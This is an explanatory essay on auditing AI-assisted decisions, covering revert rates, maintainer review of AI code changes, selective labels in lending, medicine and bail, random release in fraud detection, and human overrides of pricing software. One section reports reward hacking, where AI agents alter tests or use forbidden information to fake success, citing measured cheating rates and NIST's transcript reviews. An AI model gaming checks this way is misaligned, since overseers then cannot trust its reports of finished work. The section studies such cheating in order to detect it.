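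This is the best evidence here for trusting accepted decisions. Some of the worst software faults show up without any review, because a page stops loading or customers can't log in. If AI had caused a sudden collapse in quality, developers would probably have reverted more changes. He et al. conclude that there was no such collapse, but say they can't rule out costs to quality.

A team reverts a change only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to that change, and decides that undoing the change is better than repairing it. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes a month, of which 50 are faulty, and reverts 20 of the faulty ones. A year later it merges 2,000 a month, of which 200 are faulty. Fewer people now know the code well, so the team reverts only 40. The revert rate is 2 percent in both years, even though the share of faulty changes has doubled from 5 to 10 percent.

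Some harms also never lead to a revert. Code that works but is hard to understand slows every later change, and by the time anyone notices the slowdown, other code depends on it. He and colleagues acknowledge that counting reverts and quick fixes misses defects, incidents and maintenance problems. They add that the company may have applied its "created by AI" label mainly to safer changes, which would make AI-written code look better than it was.

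A low reversal rate is evidence against frequent, obvious failures. To find unnoticed faults, an organisation has to re-examine some of the decisions that nobody reversed.

### What a second examination found

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which experts re-examined apparent successes on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. AI agents write a change to solve each problem, and automatic tests check whether the change works. A developer of such agents could use the share of problems solved as a headline metric.

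METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the problems. Of these, 265 had passed the automatic tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to check whether the tests were rejecting good work. The tests had done so for only one of the 27 problems involved.

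The maintainers had to say whether they would merge each change and, if not, give the main reason. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each change. The maintainers approved only 68 percent of the human-written changes.

METR used the maintainers' 68 percent approval rate for people's changes as a baseline and divided each model's approval rate by it. A model with 34 percent of its changes approved would therefore have an adjusted score of 50 percent. The models' average score from the tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than their score from the maintainers before this adjustment, and 24.2 points higher after it.

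Together, the two gaps imply that the models' changes passed the tests on about 58 percent of the problems, and that the maintainers would have merged changes for about 23 percent, or 33 percent after adjustment. That would mean the maintainers rejected about 60 percent of the changes that passed the tests, or a little over 40 percent after adjustment. METR itself says that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that passed.

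The reasons varied in seriousness. Some changes did not properly solve the problem and some broke other parts of the software, errors that the tests had missed. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. These flaws don't lower the test score, but they make more work for the people who later maintain the code, so they are side effects in the sense used here.

The study has several limits:

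- The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and METR notes that more recent models might do better.
- The agents had one attempt at each problem. Human developers usually receive comments and revise their work, and METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the faults. It does not claim that the models were incapable of passing review.
- The maintainers lacked some of their usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the old human-written changes, which would have made the human baseline too high.
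- METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the baseline. With only 47 human-written changes, the true approval rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 54 to 80 percent. Over that range, the adjusted gap would run from about 15 to 29 points.

Some gap therefore seems secure, although its size is uncertain and may be smaller for current models.

The human baseline is also useful beyond software. Suppose reviewers at the invented hotel, without knowing who set each price, criticise 40 percent of the accepted AI prices and 32 percent of the prices that managers set on their own. The 8-point difference would be some evidence that the AI prices were worse, but there would be much stronger evidence that the reviewers criticise many prices whoever sets them. An audit of accepted AI decisions should include accepted human decisions wherever the organisation still has them.

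Even an excellent review when a decision is accepted can't cover what happens afterward. A hotel manager approves a price before any guest has booked, but a later reviewer knows how the stay went.

### From accepted work to useful results

Auditors may need to check outcomes several steps after acceptance. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier and compared what the two did next. Developers who used every generation of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone, recorded 180 percent more commits (saved sets of changes to code). But they worked on only 50 percent more projects and produced only 30 percent more releases (finished versions that users can install).

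The researchers also collected data from four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had generally grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, had not risen in any of the four.

These results do not show that the extra code was bad. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap between commits and releases to steps that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They say the lack of extra use could mean that the additional apps are poor or that users need time to find them, but their data can't separate these explanations. They had no direct measure of quality.

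Still, a manager who judged AI tools by commits would have overestimated the gain in released software about sixfold. A company could similarly overestimate the benefit of an AI system that drafts sales letters if it counts the letters staff approve and never checks how many customers reply. A reviewer of accepted decisions should follow each one to its last recorded outcome and note where the records stop.

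### How common false successes may be

In a false success, a system appears to have completed a task but has not. One cause is reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits a loophole to score well without doing the work. For example, an agent that has to make a failing program pass its tests might alter the tests.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published how often leading models cheated in 25 scenarios. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1 percent of the time. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

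These figures come from scenarios that Gray Swan built to measure cheating, so they do not measure how often ordinary tasks end in a false success. Many real tasks offer no tempting shortcut, and somebody may catch an agent that takes one. But the company warns that agents meet such opportunities many times a day, so even a low rate can produce many cases of cheating.

Suppose an agent completes 10,000 tasks, and one in ten offers a shortcut. At Gray Swan's rates, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat on 8 tasks, Fable 5.2 on 41 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 628. If all of this cheating went undetected, a reviewer who picked completed tasks at random would have to read about 16 of Gemini's to expect one false success, but 1,250 of Astra's. A small random sample of successes from the models that cheat least will therefore probably contain no cheating, and finding none would be weak evidence that the model doesn't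 cheat.

Software can help search the rest. NIST, the US standards institute, used a transcript review tool to look for cheating in records of AI agents' test runs, which had been collected for other purposes. In some runs, the agent had solved a task with information it was not supposed to have. Human reviewers confirmed every case of successful cheating that NIST reported, which protects against false alarms. The tool may still have missed cases, so NIST presents its figures as detected cheating rather than the models' true rates of cheating.

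## Rejected decisions and refusals: the outcome nobody sees

A reviewer can check whether a borrower repaid an approved loan, but not whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The reviewer also can't see what would have happened if a hotel had used a room rate that its manager rejected. The missing outcome is the result that the option not chosen would have had.

An outcome can be missing because the system refused an applicant or because a person rejected the system's approval. If a bank officer overturns a refusal and issues the card, the bank finds out how the applicant behaves. But officers usually overturn refusals because they have some reason to trust those applicants, so these cardholders are a poor guide to people whose refusals stood.

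What happened after people rejected a recommendation sometimes hints at what would have happened if they had accepted it. Suppose that 1,500 of the 2,000 recommendations that managers rejected at the invented hotel were price rises. In 300 of these cases, the room stayed empty at the lower price, so it would almost certainly have stayed empty at the higher price too. In the other 1,200, the room sold, and the guest might or might not have paid more.

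### Why figures from approved cases mislead

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded outcome of a case, and labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which cases have one. Lakkaraju and colleagues set out the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases them. Kleinberg and colleagues faced the same gap in their 2018 study of bail. The core difficulty, according to D'Amour's *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025), is that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process that people hope to improve.

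A hypothetical example shows how much this can hide. A bank receives 1,000 applications, approves 600 and refuses 400. Of the approved applicants, 30 default. The table gives two possibilities for the 400 refused applicants.

| | Well-aimed refusals | Refusals no better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants who default | 30 of 600 | 30 of 600 |
| Refused applicants who would have defaulted | 200 of 400 | 20 of 400 |
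| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 200 | 380 |
| Share of all would-be defaulters whom the bank refused | 87% | 40% |

The bank's records are identical in both columns, with 600 loans and a 5 percent default rate. If that rate is the headline metric, rejecting good applicants is a side effect, and the bank can't tell whether it rejected 200 of them or 380. It could even lower that rate by rejecting more people.

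Fairness measures can miss unfair treatment completely when they are calculated only from accepted cases. Equality of opportunity, a common measure, compares how often a lender accepts the people in each group who would repay. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups would repay, and the lender accepts 90 from one group and 50 from the other. The true gap is 40 percentage points. But if the lender looks only at accepted applicants, it will find that it accepted 100 percent of the people who would repay in both groups. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that this measure always shows a gap of zero among accepted cases, however unfair the lender is.

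The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, but Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy on observed outcomes may overstate true accuracy. This would happen if, for instance, many people denied bail would not have reoffended.

### Older versions in credit and medicine

Lenders have long addressed this problem with reject inference, in which an analyst estimates how refused applicants would have repaid, usually from the behaviour of approved ones. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (Kamat, 2026) reports that Crook and Banasik tested the assumption behind this method in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions.

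Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, which Begg and Greenes described in 1983. Doctors give the definitive test for a disease mostly to patients they suspect of having it. A study that includes only patients who had the definitive test can therefore misjudge how well a cheaper test works.

In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three AI models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The models learned from patients whose doctors had ordered catheterisation, an invasive test of the heart's arteries, and predicted which of them would go on to have a stent or bypass. Given one patient who had such treatment and one who did not, the models ranked the first as higher risk 74 to 77 percent of the time. The researchers then tested the models on patients who had not had catheterisation,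 using serious heart events within 30 days as the outcome. The models ranked the patient who had such an event higher only 38 to 48 percent of the time, which is worse than chance.

Some invented numbers show how a model can end up worse than chance:

- Of 1,000 patients with a normal ECG, 50 have a heart problem that the ECG can't detect. Doctors notice other signs, such as chest pain, and test 45 of these 50. They also test 95 of the 950 healthy patients. So 45 of the 140 tested patients are ill, or 32 percent, compared with 5 of the 860 untested ones, or 0.6 percent.
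- Of 1,000 patients with a slightly abnormal ECG, 150 are ill. Doctors test 900 of the 1,000, including 135 of the ill ones. The illness rate is 15 percent among both tested and untested patients.

A model trained only on tested patients will predict higher risk for patients with a normal ECG than for those with an abnormal one, but among untested patients, those with an abnormal ECG are at higher risk.

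The 30-day events are an imperfect sign of missed disease, so the models were bound to do somewhat worse on untested patients. But that alone would not explain a reversed ranking, and models trained only on types of disease that show up clearly on an ECG still ranked patients correctly about 68 to 71 percent of the time. Refused cases can differ in kind from approved ones, so it isn't safe for an auditor to assume they are the same but slightly worse.

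### Estimating from similar approved cases

The easiest remedy is to match refused cases with similar approved ones. A bank might estimate how a refused applicant would have behaved by looking at approved applicants with a similar income, debt and credit history. This works if outcomes are "missing at random", which means that once the analyst has accounted for everything on file, knowing the decision would not help predict the outcome.

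Refused applicants can't be assumed to do as well as approved applicants with the same file if the decisions depended on unrecorded information. If an officer refused someone after an evasive phone call, for example, approved applicants with the same file are probably better risks. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of bail decisions, where judges may rely on information missing from the data, and warns that ignoring it makes evaluations misleading.

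Unrecorded information is less of a problem for automatic refusals, because the software uses only recorded inputs. But a strict cut-off creates another problem, because it may leave no approved cases similar to the refused ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail under selective labels even when all relevant information is recorded.

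In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) assembled 390,644 loan applications made to the online lender LendingClub in 2012, of which only 53,367 had become loans with a known result. LendingClub had issued no loans for the 180,903 applications with a recorded credit score below 660. Any estimate of how these people would have repaid is therefore an extrapolation from borrowers with better scores.

Mansouri used these data to compare three models for predicting default, judging each by its average error on the worst 5 percent of predictions. Among approved borrowers, a model that gave extra weight to past defaults did best, with an error of 0.661. When Mansouri added estimates for refused applicants, that model's error rose to 0.813 and it came last, behind models at 0.805 and 0.733. The new ranking depends on extrapolation, so it may also be wrong. But a lender that chose its model using only approved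 loans would have had little reason to trust its choice.

Filling in the missing outcomes with predictions can also distort comparisons between groups, even when the predictions are equally wrong for each group. Suppose a lender refuses 60 percent of one group and 20 percent of another, and its predictions overstate the repayment rate of refused applicants by 10 percentage points in both. The lender will then overestimate the first group's overall repayment rate by 6 points and the second's by 2, which shifts the gap between them by 4 points.

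Another approach is to assume that a certain kind of case would have ended badly if several experts consistently refuse it. De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed using this consistency to fill some of the gaps in training data. It is much less suitable for an audit, because if all the experts share a mistaken belief, the analyst will record that belief as fact.

### Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

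When several people decide similar cases, the lenient ones approve some applicants whom the strict ones would refuse. The lenient reviewers' records therefore include some outcomes that are missing from the strict reviewers' records.

Suppose a bank randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to each of two officers. The lenient officer approves 900, of whom 90 default, and the strict officer approves 700, of whom 50 default. The lenient officer's 200 extra approvals lead to 40 extra defaults, so about 160 of those 200 people repay. This implies that the strict officer turned away about 160 applicants who would have repaid.

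*The Selective Labels Problem* uses such differences to compare people with software, in a method called contraction. The software ranks the lenient officer's 900 approved applicants by risk, and the analyst removes the 200 riskiest. That leaves 700, the number the strict officer approved. If only 42 of these 700 defaulted, the software would have done better than the strict officer at the same approval rate. This calculation uses only real outcomes. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), the method showed that algorithms could outperform some judges in bail cases.

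The comparison works only if applicants are assigned to the officers almost at random. If the bank sends its hardest cases to the strict officer, the two groups of applicants are not alike. The estimate of 160 wrongly refused applicants is also valid only if the officers differ in strictness rather than skill, which often isn't true. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* discusses a study by Chan and colleagues of radiologists who looked for pneumonia in X-rays. The radiologists who more often diagnosed it in healthy patients also missed more real cases. If the lenient loan officer is similarly less skilled, some of the 40 extra defaults came from applicants whom any skilled officer would have refused, and the estimate of 160 is wrong.

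The method also reveals nothing about the 100 applicants whom even the lenient officer refused. It is hard to apply to software that uses one cut-off everywhere. A bank could compare branches with different cut-offs, or the months before and after a change in the cut-off, but only if the applicants were otherwise similar.

### Bounding the unknown

An analyst who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can calculate the best and worst cases instead. At the invented bank, the 400 refused applicants might all have repaid or all have defaulted, so if the bank had approved everyone, the default rate would have been somewhere between 3 and 43 percent. This range must contain the true rate, but it is too wide to be of much use.

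A limited assumption can narrow the range. Mansouri restricts how far the odds of an outcome can differ between observed and hidden cases that look the same on file. For simplicity, suppose all the bank's applicants look the same on file, and the odds of default among refused applicants are between a quarter and four times those among approved applicants. Between 5 and 70 of the 400 refused applicants would then have defaulted. The overall default rate would be between 3.5 and 10 percent, and the bank would have refused at least 330 people who would have repaid.

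The method's weakness is that the bank can't learn the factor of four from its own records. Mansouri tested the effect of using a wrong factor by taking loans with known results and hiding about 55 percent of the results. The odds differed by a factor of up to three between hidden and visible loans. When Mansouri assumed no difference, the method ranked the models in all 120 comparisons and got 16 wrong. When Mansouri used the correct factor and measured errors over the worst 5 percent of predictions, the method ranked the models in 37 of 60 comparisons, all correctly, and left the other 23 undecided.

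Mansouri was mainly interested in rare, large errors, which refusals can hide especially well. Collecting more of the same data helps only up to a point, because some outcomes stay hidden. In a simulation, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 cases narrowed the average range for these errors from 0.614 to 0.147, but no amount of further data could have brought it below about 0.095.

Revealing some of those outcomes helps much more, particularly if the analyst chooses them well. In the test with hidden loan results, Mansouri uncovered about 16 percent of them. Choosing the ones that would narrow the range most removed a median of 61 percent of the uncertainty, while choosing at random removed 16 percent. Those loans had real results to uncover, but a refused applicant has no repayment record, so a lender has to look elsewhere or make the loan.

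### Investigating refused cases afresh

Some refusals depend on a fact that was already true or false at the time, so a new investigation can establish whether the refusal was right without reversing it. If a card purchase was refused, an investigator can call the cardholder and ask whether the purchase was theirs. US states can investigate samples of denied unemployment claims for the same reason, since whether a claimant met the conditions for the benefit was already settled.

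The investigator needs evidence beyond the original file, because someone who rereads the same incomplete file may repeat the system's mistake. Investigation works poorly when the refusal rested on a prediction, because no interview can establish whether an applicant would have repaid a loan over five years. A bank can sometimes find out how refused applicants handled loans from other lenders, but only if another lender accepted them, and the terms may have been different.

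Financial markets are a favourable case for auditing rejections because prices keep moving whether or not a trader buys. Kamat examined what happened after an automated crypto token trading system turned down 2,997 opportunities over about nine days in April 2026. The data included a matching record of later prices for 1,455 of them, or 48.55 percent.

Even here, a later price doesn't show what a trade would have earned, because the system's own order might have pushed the price up or failed to find a seller. Kamat therefore reports price movements and makes no claim about lost profits.

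The gaps in the follow-up also varied by rule, with coverage ranging from 33 to 72 percent among the system's seven rules for turning down a trade. In October 2026 Kamat published a correction explaining that the data did not come from the planned schedule of checks. The tracker had started late, missing 731 of the cases, and it kept only one record per token, so each new rejection of a token ended the follow-up of the previous one. Any comparison of the seven rules using these prices would partly have reflected how the tracker worked. An organisation that follows up refused cases should therefore report how many it failed to trace for each reason for refusal.

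### Random release

The most direct way to learn what would have happened is to let it happen in a few cases. In random release, the system lets through a small random share of the cases it would have refused, and the organisation records the outcomes. Manapat, in *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, described the method at a conference in 2015, when the payments company Stripe was using machine learning to block fraudulent card payments. A later talk, recorded in 2018 as Manapat, in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, included a worked example with made-up figures:

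1. Stripe processes 1,000,000 charges. The model gives 900,000 of them a low risk score and flags the other 100,000.
2. All the unflagged charges go through. In time, 10,000 prove fraudulent and 890,000 legitimate.
3. Stripe would normally block every flagged charge. Instead it lets through a random 5 percent, or 5,000 charges, and blocks the other 95,000.
4. Of the 5,000 released charges, 4,000 prove fraudulent and 1,000 legitimate.
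5. Since Stripe released one flagged charge in 20, each released charge stands for 20. So about 80,000 of the flagged charges are fraud and about 20,000 come from honest customers.
6. Total fraud is about 80,000 + 10,000 = 90,000 charges. The model catches 80,000 of these, or 89 percent.

If the headline metric had been the share of completed payments that turn out to be fraudulent, blocking every flagged charge would have looked like a great success for Stripe, because the figure would have fallen from 9 percent without the model to 1.1 percent. But it would have left out the 20,000 honest customers whose payments failed, one in five of everyone the model flagged. A count of blocked payments would have been even worse, because it would have included those customers among the successes.

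The estimate depends on releasing payments at random. If staff choose which payments to let through, they will choose those that look safest. With random selection, nobody needs to know why the model flagged a charge or whether a similar unflagged one exists. If the charges are independent, the 95 percent margin of error on the estimate of 20,000 honest customers is about 1,100 either way.

But charges often aren't independent. A fraudster whose payment fails may try the same card again. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of release, someone who tries ten times has a 40 percent chance of getting through at least once. Manapat solves this by making one random choice for the whole checkout session, so that all the attempts in it succeed or fail together.

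Manapat also recommends releasing more charges near the cut-off, where the model is least sure, and very few with the highest scores. The analyst then weights each released charge by one divided by its chance of release, so a charge with a one-in-five chance counts five times. Releasing so few high-scoring charges lets less fraud through, but it can make the estimates unstable. If Stripe releases only one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring charges, each one released counts 10,000 times. Manapat showed a chart in which estimates over a rolling 90-day window jumped whenever such a charge entered or left the window.

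The released cases also help improve the system. Manapat describes a company that retrains its fraud model after a year, using the same method, and finds that the new model performs much worse. The old model had been blocking the most recognisable fraud, so the new one had little of it to learn from. Random release keeps some of that fraud in the data. The company can also use the released charges to estimate how a higher cut-off would have worked, without trying it on customers.

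### When decisions change who applies

Retraining is riskier when people respond to the system's decisions. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies systems that repeatedly learn from the people they accept while the population adapts to those systems.

They show that the model can go badly wrong even before anyone adapts. In a simplified version of their example, 1,000 applicants would all repay, 100 of one type and 900 of another. The lender's model is so crude that it can rate one type higher only by rating the other lower. At first it rates the smaller group slightly higher, so the lender accepts those 100 and refuses the rest. All 100 repay, and each round of retraining on their outcomes widens the gap between the two ratings. Training on all 1,000 outcomes would have led the model to rate the two types alike.

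Valdrighi and colleagues propose training the model on real outcomes for accepted applicants and on near-worst-case assumptions for refused ones. They tested this in a simulated lending market where the lender's assessments changed applicants' credit scores. Of the methods they tried, it produced the model closest to the one they would have got with full information. But the method needs a limit on how sharply repayment can differ between similar applicants, and a lender with a fixed cut-off can't learn that limit from accepted applicants alone. In one experiment, they estimated the limit from a small group of applicants accepted at random.

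If a bank gains a reputation for refusing self-employed people, many of them may also stop applying. They won't appear among its refusals, so neither a new investigation nor random release will reach them. Like the insurer that lost its healthy customers, the bank needs to compare its applicants with those of earlier years or with the local population to notice who is missing.

### Whether random release is acceptable

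The obvious objection to random release is that the company knowingly exposes people to harm. In Manapat's example, Stripe lets through 4,000 fraudulent charges that it could have stopped. Cardholders have to dispute them, and the shops that accepted the payments lose the money. It is unfair to make a shop pay for a test that mainly benefits Stripe's model, even if the shop later gains from better fraud detection.

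Refusals also harm people, and the harm continues for as long as nobody measures it. In the example, about 19,000 honest customers had their payments blocked, and more will have theirs blocked next month. IBM Research (2021), in slides on learning from selective labels, treats the choice as a trade-off between the cost of exploratory approvals now and better decisions later. Suppose a lender needs 80 percent of a certain group to repay in order to break even, and believes that 75 percent would. If the lender is right, lending €1 each to 100 of them costs it about €5. If 85 percent actually repay, it gains about €5 on every 100 such loans from then on. This calculation leaves out the borrowers, who may be left with debts and a damaged credit record if they default.

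The release can often be much smaller. If Stripe let through 1 percent of flagged charges instead of 5, it would admit about 800 frauds rather than 4,000. The margin of error on the number of honest customers would grow from about 1,100 to about 2,500, but the estimate would still be precise enough to show a serious problem. Manapat suggests giving the team a fixed monthly budget, such as $10,000, for fraud it lets through on purpose.

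Random release therefore seems acceptable when each possible loss is small and reversible, and the organisation pays for it. Small card payments meet these conditions if the payment company reimburses the shops. A lender could offer refused applicants a small loan, but not a mortgage, because they might lose their home. Catheterising patients at random would be much harder to justify because the procedure is invasive, and so would releasing defendants at random when a judge thinks they are likely to hurt someone. Researchers in those fields do better to use existing differences between doctors or judges. An organisation can also exclude its most dangerous cases from the release, as long as it doesn't apply the results to them.

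The invented hotel could do this at almost no risk. Suppose it selects 100 of the 2,000 rejected recommendations at random and uses the recommended prices anyway. Of these rooms, 55 sell, so about 1,100 of the 2,000 would have sold at the rejected prices. But 12 of the 100 lead to a complaint about value for money, compared with 2 in every 100 where the managers' own price stayed in place. That suggests the managers' rejections prevented about 200 complaints, a benefit not included in booked revenue.

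## Corrected decisions: what a human change reveals

A corrected decision gives reviewers two answers to the same case, one from the system and one from a person. Either answer may be right or wrong, which makes four possibilities, so a correction alone doesn't show that the system was wrong or that the person was right.

"Right" here means that the output served the organisation well, including by avoiding harms that the headline metric doesn't measure. A system can be wrong in this sense without making an error, because it may have lacked a fact that the person knew. In the table, the invented hotel's system recommends €120 for a double room on a Saturday, and the manager changes it to €140.

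| Who was right | Invented case | The system | The manager | The rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the manager | A band announced a concert that morning, and the room sells at €140. | It lacked the news. | Knew something useful. | They let the change through, but offer no quick way to update the system. |
| Only the system | The manager restores last year's price, and the room stays empty. | It worked. | Acted from habit. | They allow changes without a reason. |
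| Both | €120 fills the hotel. €140 leaves some rooms empty, but the staff cope better. | It served its target. | Served a different aim. | They don't say how to weigh full rooms against good service. |
| Neither | A festival would fill the hotel at €200. The manager has heard about it but raises the price too little. | It lacked the news. | Stayed too close to the recommendation. | They make nobody responsible for tracking big events. |

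Suppose reviewers examine all 1,000 of the hotel's corrected decisions and find that only the manager was right in 400, only the system in 250, both in 200 and neither in 150. The system was therefore wrong in 550 cases rather than 1,000, and the managers were wrong in 400. If developers retrained the system to copy the managers' prices, 400 of its 1,000 training examples would have the wrong price.

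### Why people leave a bad price alone

A low correction rate doesn't prove that a system is sound, because correcting decisions takes work. That is one reason the hotel managers Garcia and colleagues studied changed prices so rarely. An earlier study of the same hotels, *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations*, calculates that a manager at the median hotel would have to enter about 300 prices by hand to update the next two months. More than half of all price changes came from managers accepting a full week's recommendations for a room. The timing of changes also followed the managers' schedules. At one hotel, a quarter of the changes fell on Saturdays and only 4 percent on Thursdays, so a bad price could stand for days because nobody was working on prices.

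Garcia and colleagues argue that this inertia affects the recommendations themselves. The company that supplies the software advertises its clients' revenue gains, so it benefits when managers act on its advice. Changing a recommendation costs the company nothing, whereas changing a price costs a manager time. The researchers model the manager's choice in steps:

1. The manager sees the current price and the recommendation, and decides whether the price is worth any attention.
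2. If it is, the manager gives it some thought and may remember a relevant fact. The manager can then copy the recommendation.
3. Otherwise, the manager makes a further effort to work out a different price.

A bigger recommended change is more likely to get the manager's attention, so the supplier has a reason to exaggerate. The researchers had no access to the algorithm, but they estimated from managers' responses that its recommendations overstated the necessary change by a factor of about 1.2. If the best price had risen from €100 to €110, the software would have recommended €112.

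When managers entered their own price, they changed it by an average of 0.72 percent for every 1 percent the software recommended. From these cases alone, a reviewer would estimate that the software exaggerates price changes by a factor of 1 divided by 0.72, or about 1.39. That estimate is too high because, in the model, managers are more likely to set their own price when what they know contradicts the recommendation.

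Managers were also least likely to correct the largest recommended price changes. When the recommended change exceeded 10 percent, 95 percent of the price changes they made matched the recommendation exactly. Correction matters most for these recommendations, because exaggerating a change by a given proportion adds more euros when the change is large.

### Why people step in

For *Heuristics and biases in human–algorithm interaction and hotel revenue management override decision-making* (2024), Mohammed and Denizci Guillet interviewed 20 people who manage hotel prices, with experience in more than 25 markets. They found that mental shortcuts, personal characteristics and the organisation influenced when people overrode the software. Their follow-up, *Application of heuristics to revenue management systems override decision-making* (2025), quotes 20 interviewees and adds a survey of 172 managers.

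Many interviewees said they had information that the software lacked, usually about the local market. Others had different goals from the software. One manager, for example, described adjusting the system toward personal performance targets. A change like this doesn't show that either the manager or the software miscalculated. Some managers made changes hoping that the software would learn from them.

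Habit and fear are harder to detect, because people seldom give them as reasons. HSMAI's report, by the same two researchers, describes managers who keep existing settings because they are used to them, and managers who choose cautious prices because they fear a loss more than they value an equal gain. Fear of blame may add to this caution. Garcia and colleagues point out that whoever makes the final decision is usually held responsible for a mistake, while the algorithm's designer largely escapes blame. The same fear could also lead managers to accept recommendations, since they can at least blame the software if one turns out to be bad.

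The follow-up study classifies much of this behaviour as bias. It found that overconfident managers tended to report worse hotel performance. But the respondents were volunteers describing their own hotels, and the study measured performance by room rates, occupancy and revenue per room. HSMAI's report also says the hotel industry has no objective measure of whether an override succeeded. Without one, it is hard to distinguish an overconfident manager from one who knows the market better than the software.

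Employers influence the correction rate too. One interviewee's company set a target to limit the number of overrides. HSMAI's report recommends a ceiling of 20 percent, whereas Mohammed and Denizci Guillet (2025) say in *Sharpen Your Pricing Skills*, a set of slides for hotel managers, that managers override more than 40 percent of recommendations. Another interviewee's company encouraged staff to change only the system's inputs, so an auditor there who counted only changed prices could miss most of their changes.

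### What the case for full automation leaves out

Garcia and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the software set every price. They first calculated how much each hotel would lose if its prices never changed. The managers avoided only 1 to 3 percent of that loss. Full automation would have avoided 4 to 36 percent, depending on the hotel, and about 80 percent of the gain came from changing prices more often.

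An earlier version, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Decisions* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2021), used about 5.5 million prices and estimated that automation would reduce losses by about 10 percent at most of the hotels. The size of the gain is therefore uncertain, and no hotel tested it by automating its prices. Still, the estimates are a good reason not to assume that human oversight pays for itself.

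The same estimates imply that between 64 and 96 percent of the variation in the best price came from information that only the managers had. Full automation discards this information and performs better only because managers so rarely had time to use it. In the researchers' simulations, keeping managers in charge worked better than full automation when they knew enough and could change prices easily enough. A hotel could therefore try making corrections easier before abolishing them.

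The University of Salzburg, which employs one of the researchers, says in its summary *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers* that full automation would increase hotel revenues. But the study itself leaves open whether the "optimal" price is best for revenue, profit, reputation or some combination of these. Its data covered recommendations, prices and bookings, so the researchers couldn't weigh extra revenue against what happened during the stay.

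In their example, a manager might know that the hotel's chef is on leave. The manager might then keep the price high so that the kitchen has fewer guests to feed. Software that filled the hotel that weekend could earn more while the guests ate badly, and booked revenue would not reflect the bad meals.

### When staff catch a wrong score

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made better use of their own knowledge. They decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, and since August 2016 software has given most reports a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide. Because of a technical fault, some of the scores they saw were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared how staff had treated the right and wrong ones.

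Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 percent of the others. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, and for 15 percent of the other investigated families. This suggests that staff had recognised families who did need help.

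Staff were worse at noticing scores that were too high. For the highest-risk reports, the software displayed a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They overrode 34 percent of these labels, and 43 percent of those that the software had displayed by mistake. Because they also overrode many labels that the software had calculated correctly, a reviewer couldn't have concluded from an override alone that the label was wrong.

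Some overrides of correct labels were probably reasonable, because the score measures only risk. Staff also have to consider what the caller said, whether there has been a recent investigation, and how many cases the county can handle. In this study, "wrong" means miscalculated. A correctly calculated score can still predict badly, and the study doesn't establish how often staff noticed that.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could look up the original records, which were correct even when the software had misread them. Staff had also learned to make these decisions before the software arrived, and the researchers don't know whether people hired later would do as well. The hotel managers had useful knowledge too, but little time to apply it to hundreds of prices. Before drawing strong conclusions from a correction, or the lack of one, an auditor should find out whether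 staff had independent information and enough time to use it.

### Experiments that blocked or changed overrides

An experiment can estimate what would have happened without a correction, which the records of the corrected case can't show. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at the online fashion retailer Zalando, where software sets the discounts. Managers can lower prices further, but they have to choose one discount for all countries.

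The first experiment covered the half of the managers' changes that a forecast rated worst for profit margins. For 15 days, Zalando blocked a random selection of these changes without telling the managers. Blocking them raised prices by 30 percent and cut revenue by 60 percent, but it increased profit by 237 percent. Profit clearly rose, though the percentage is a poor measure of the amounts involved because some of these products would otherwise have lost money. If Zalando had judged these discounts by revenue, it would have considered them a great success.

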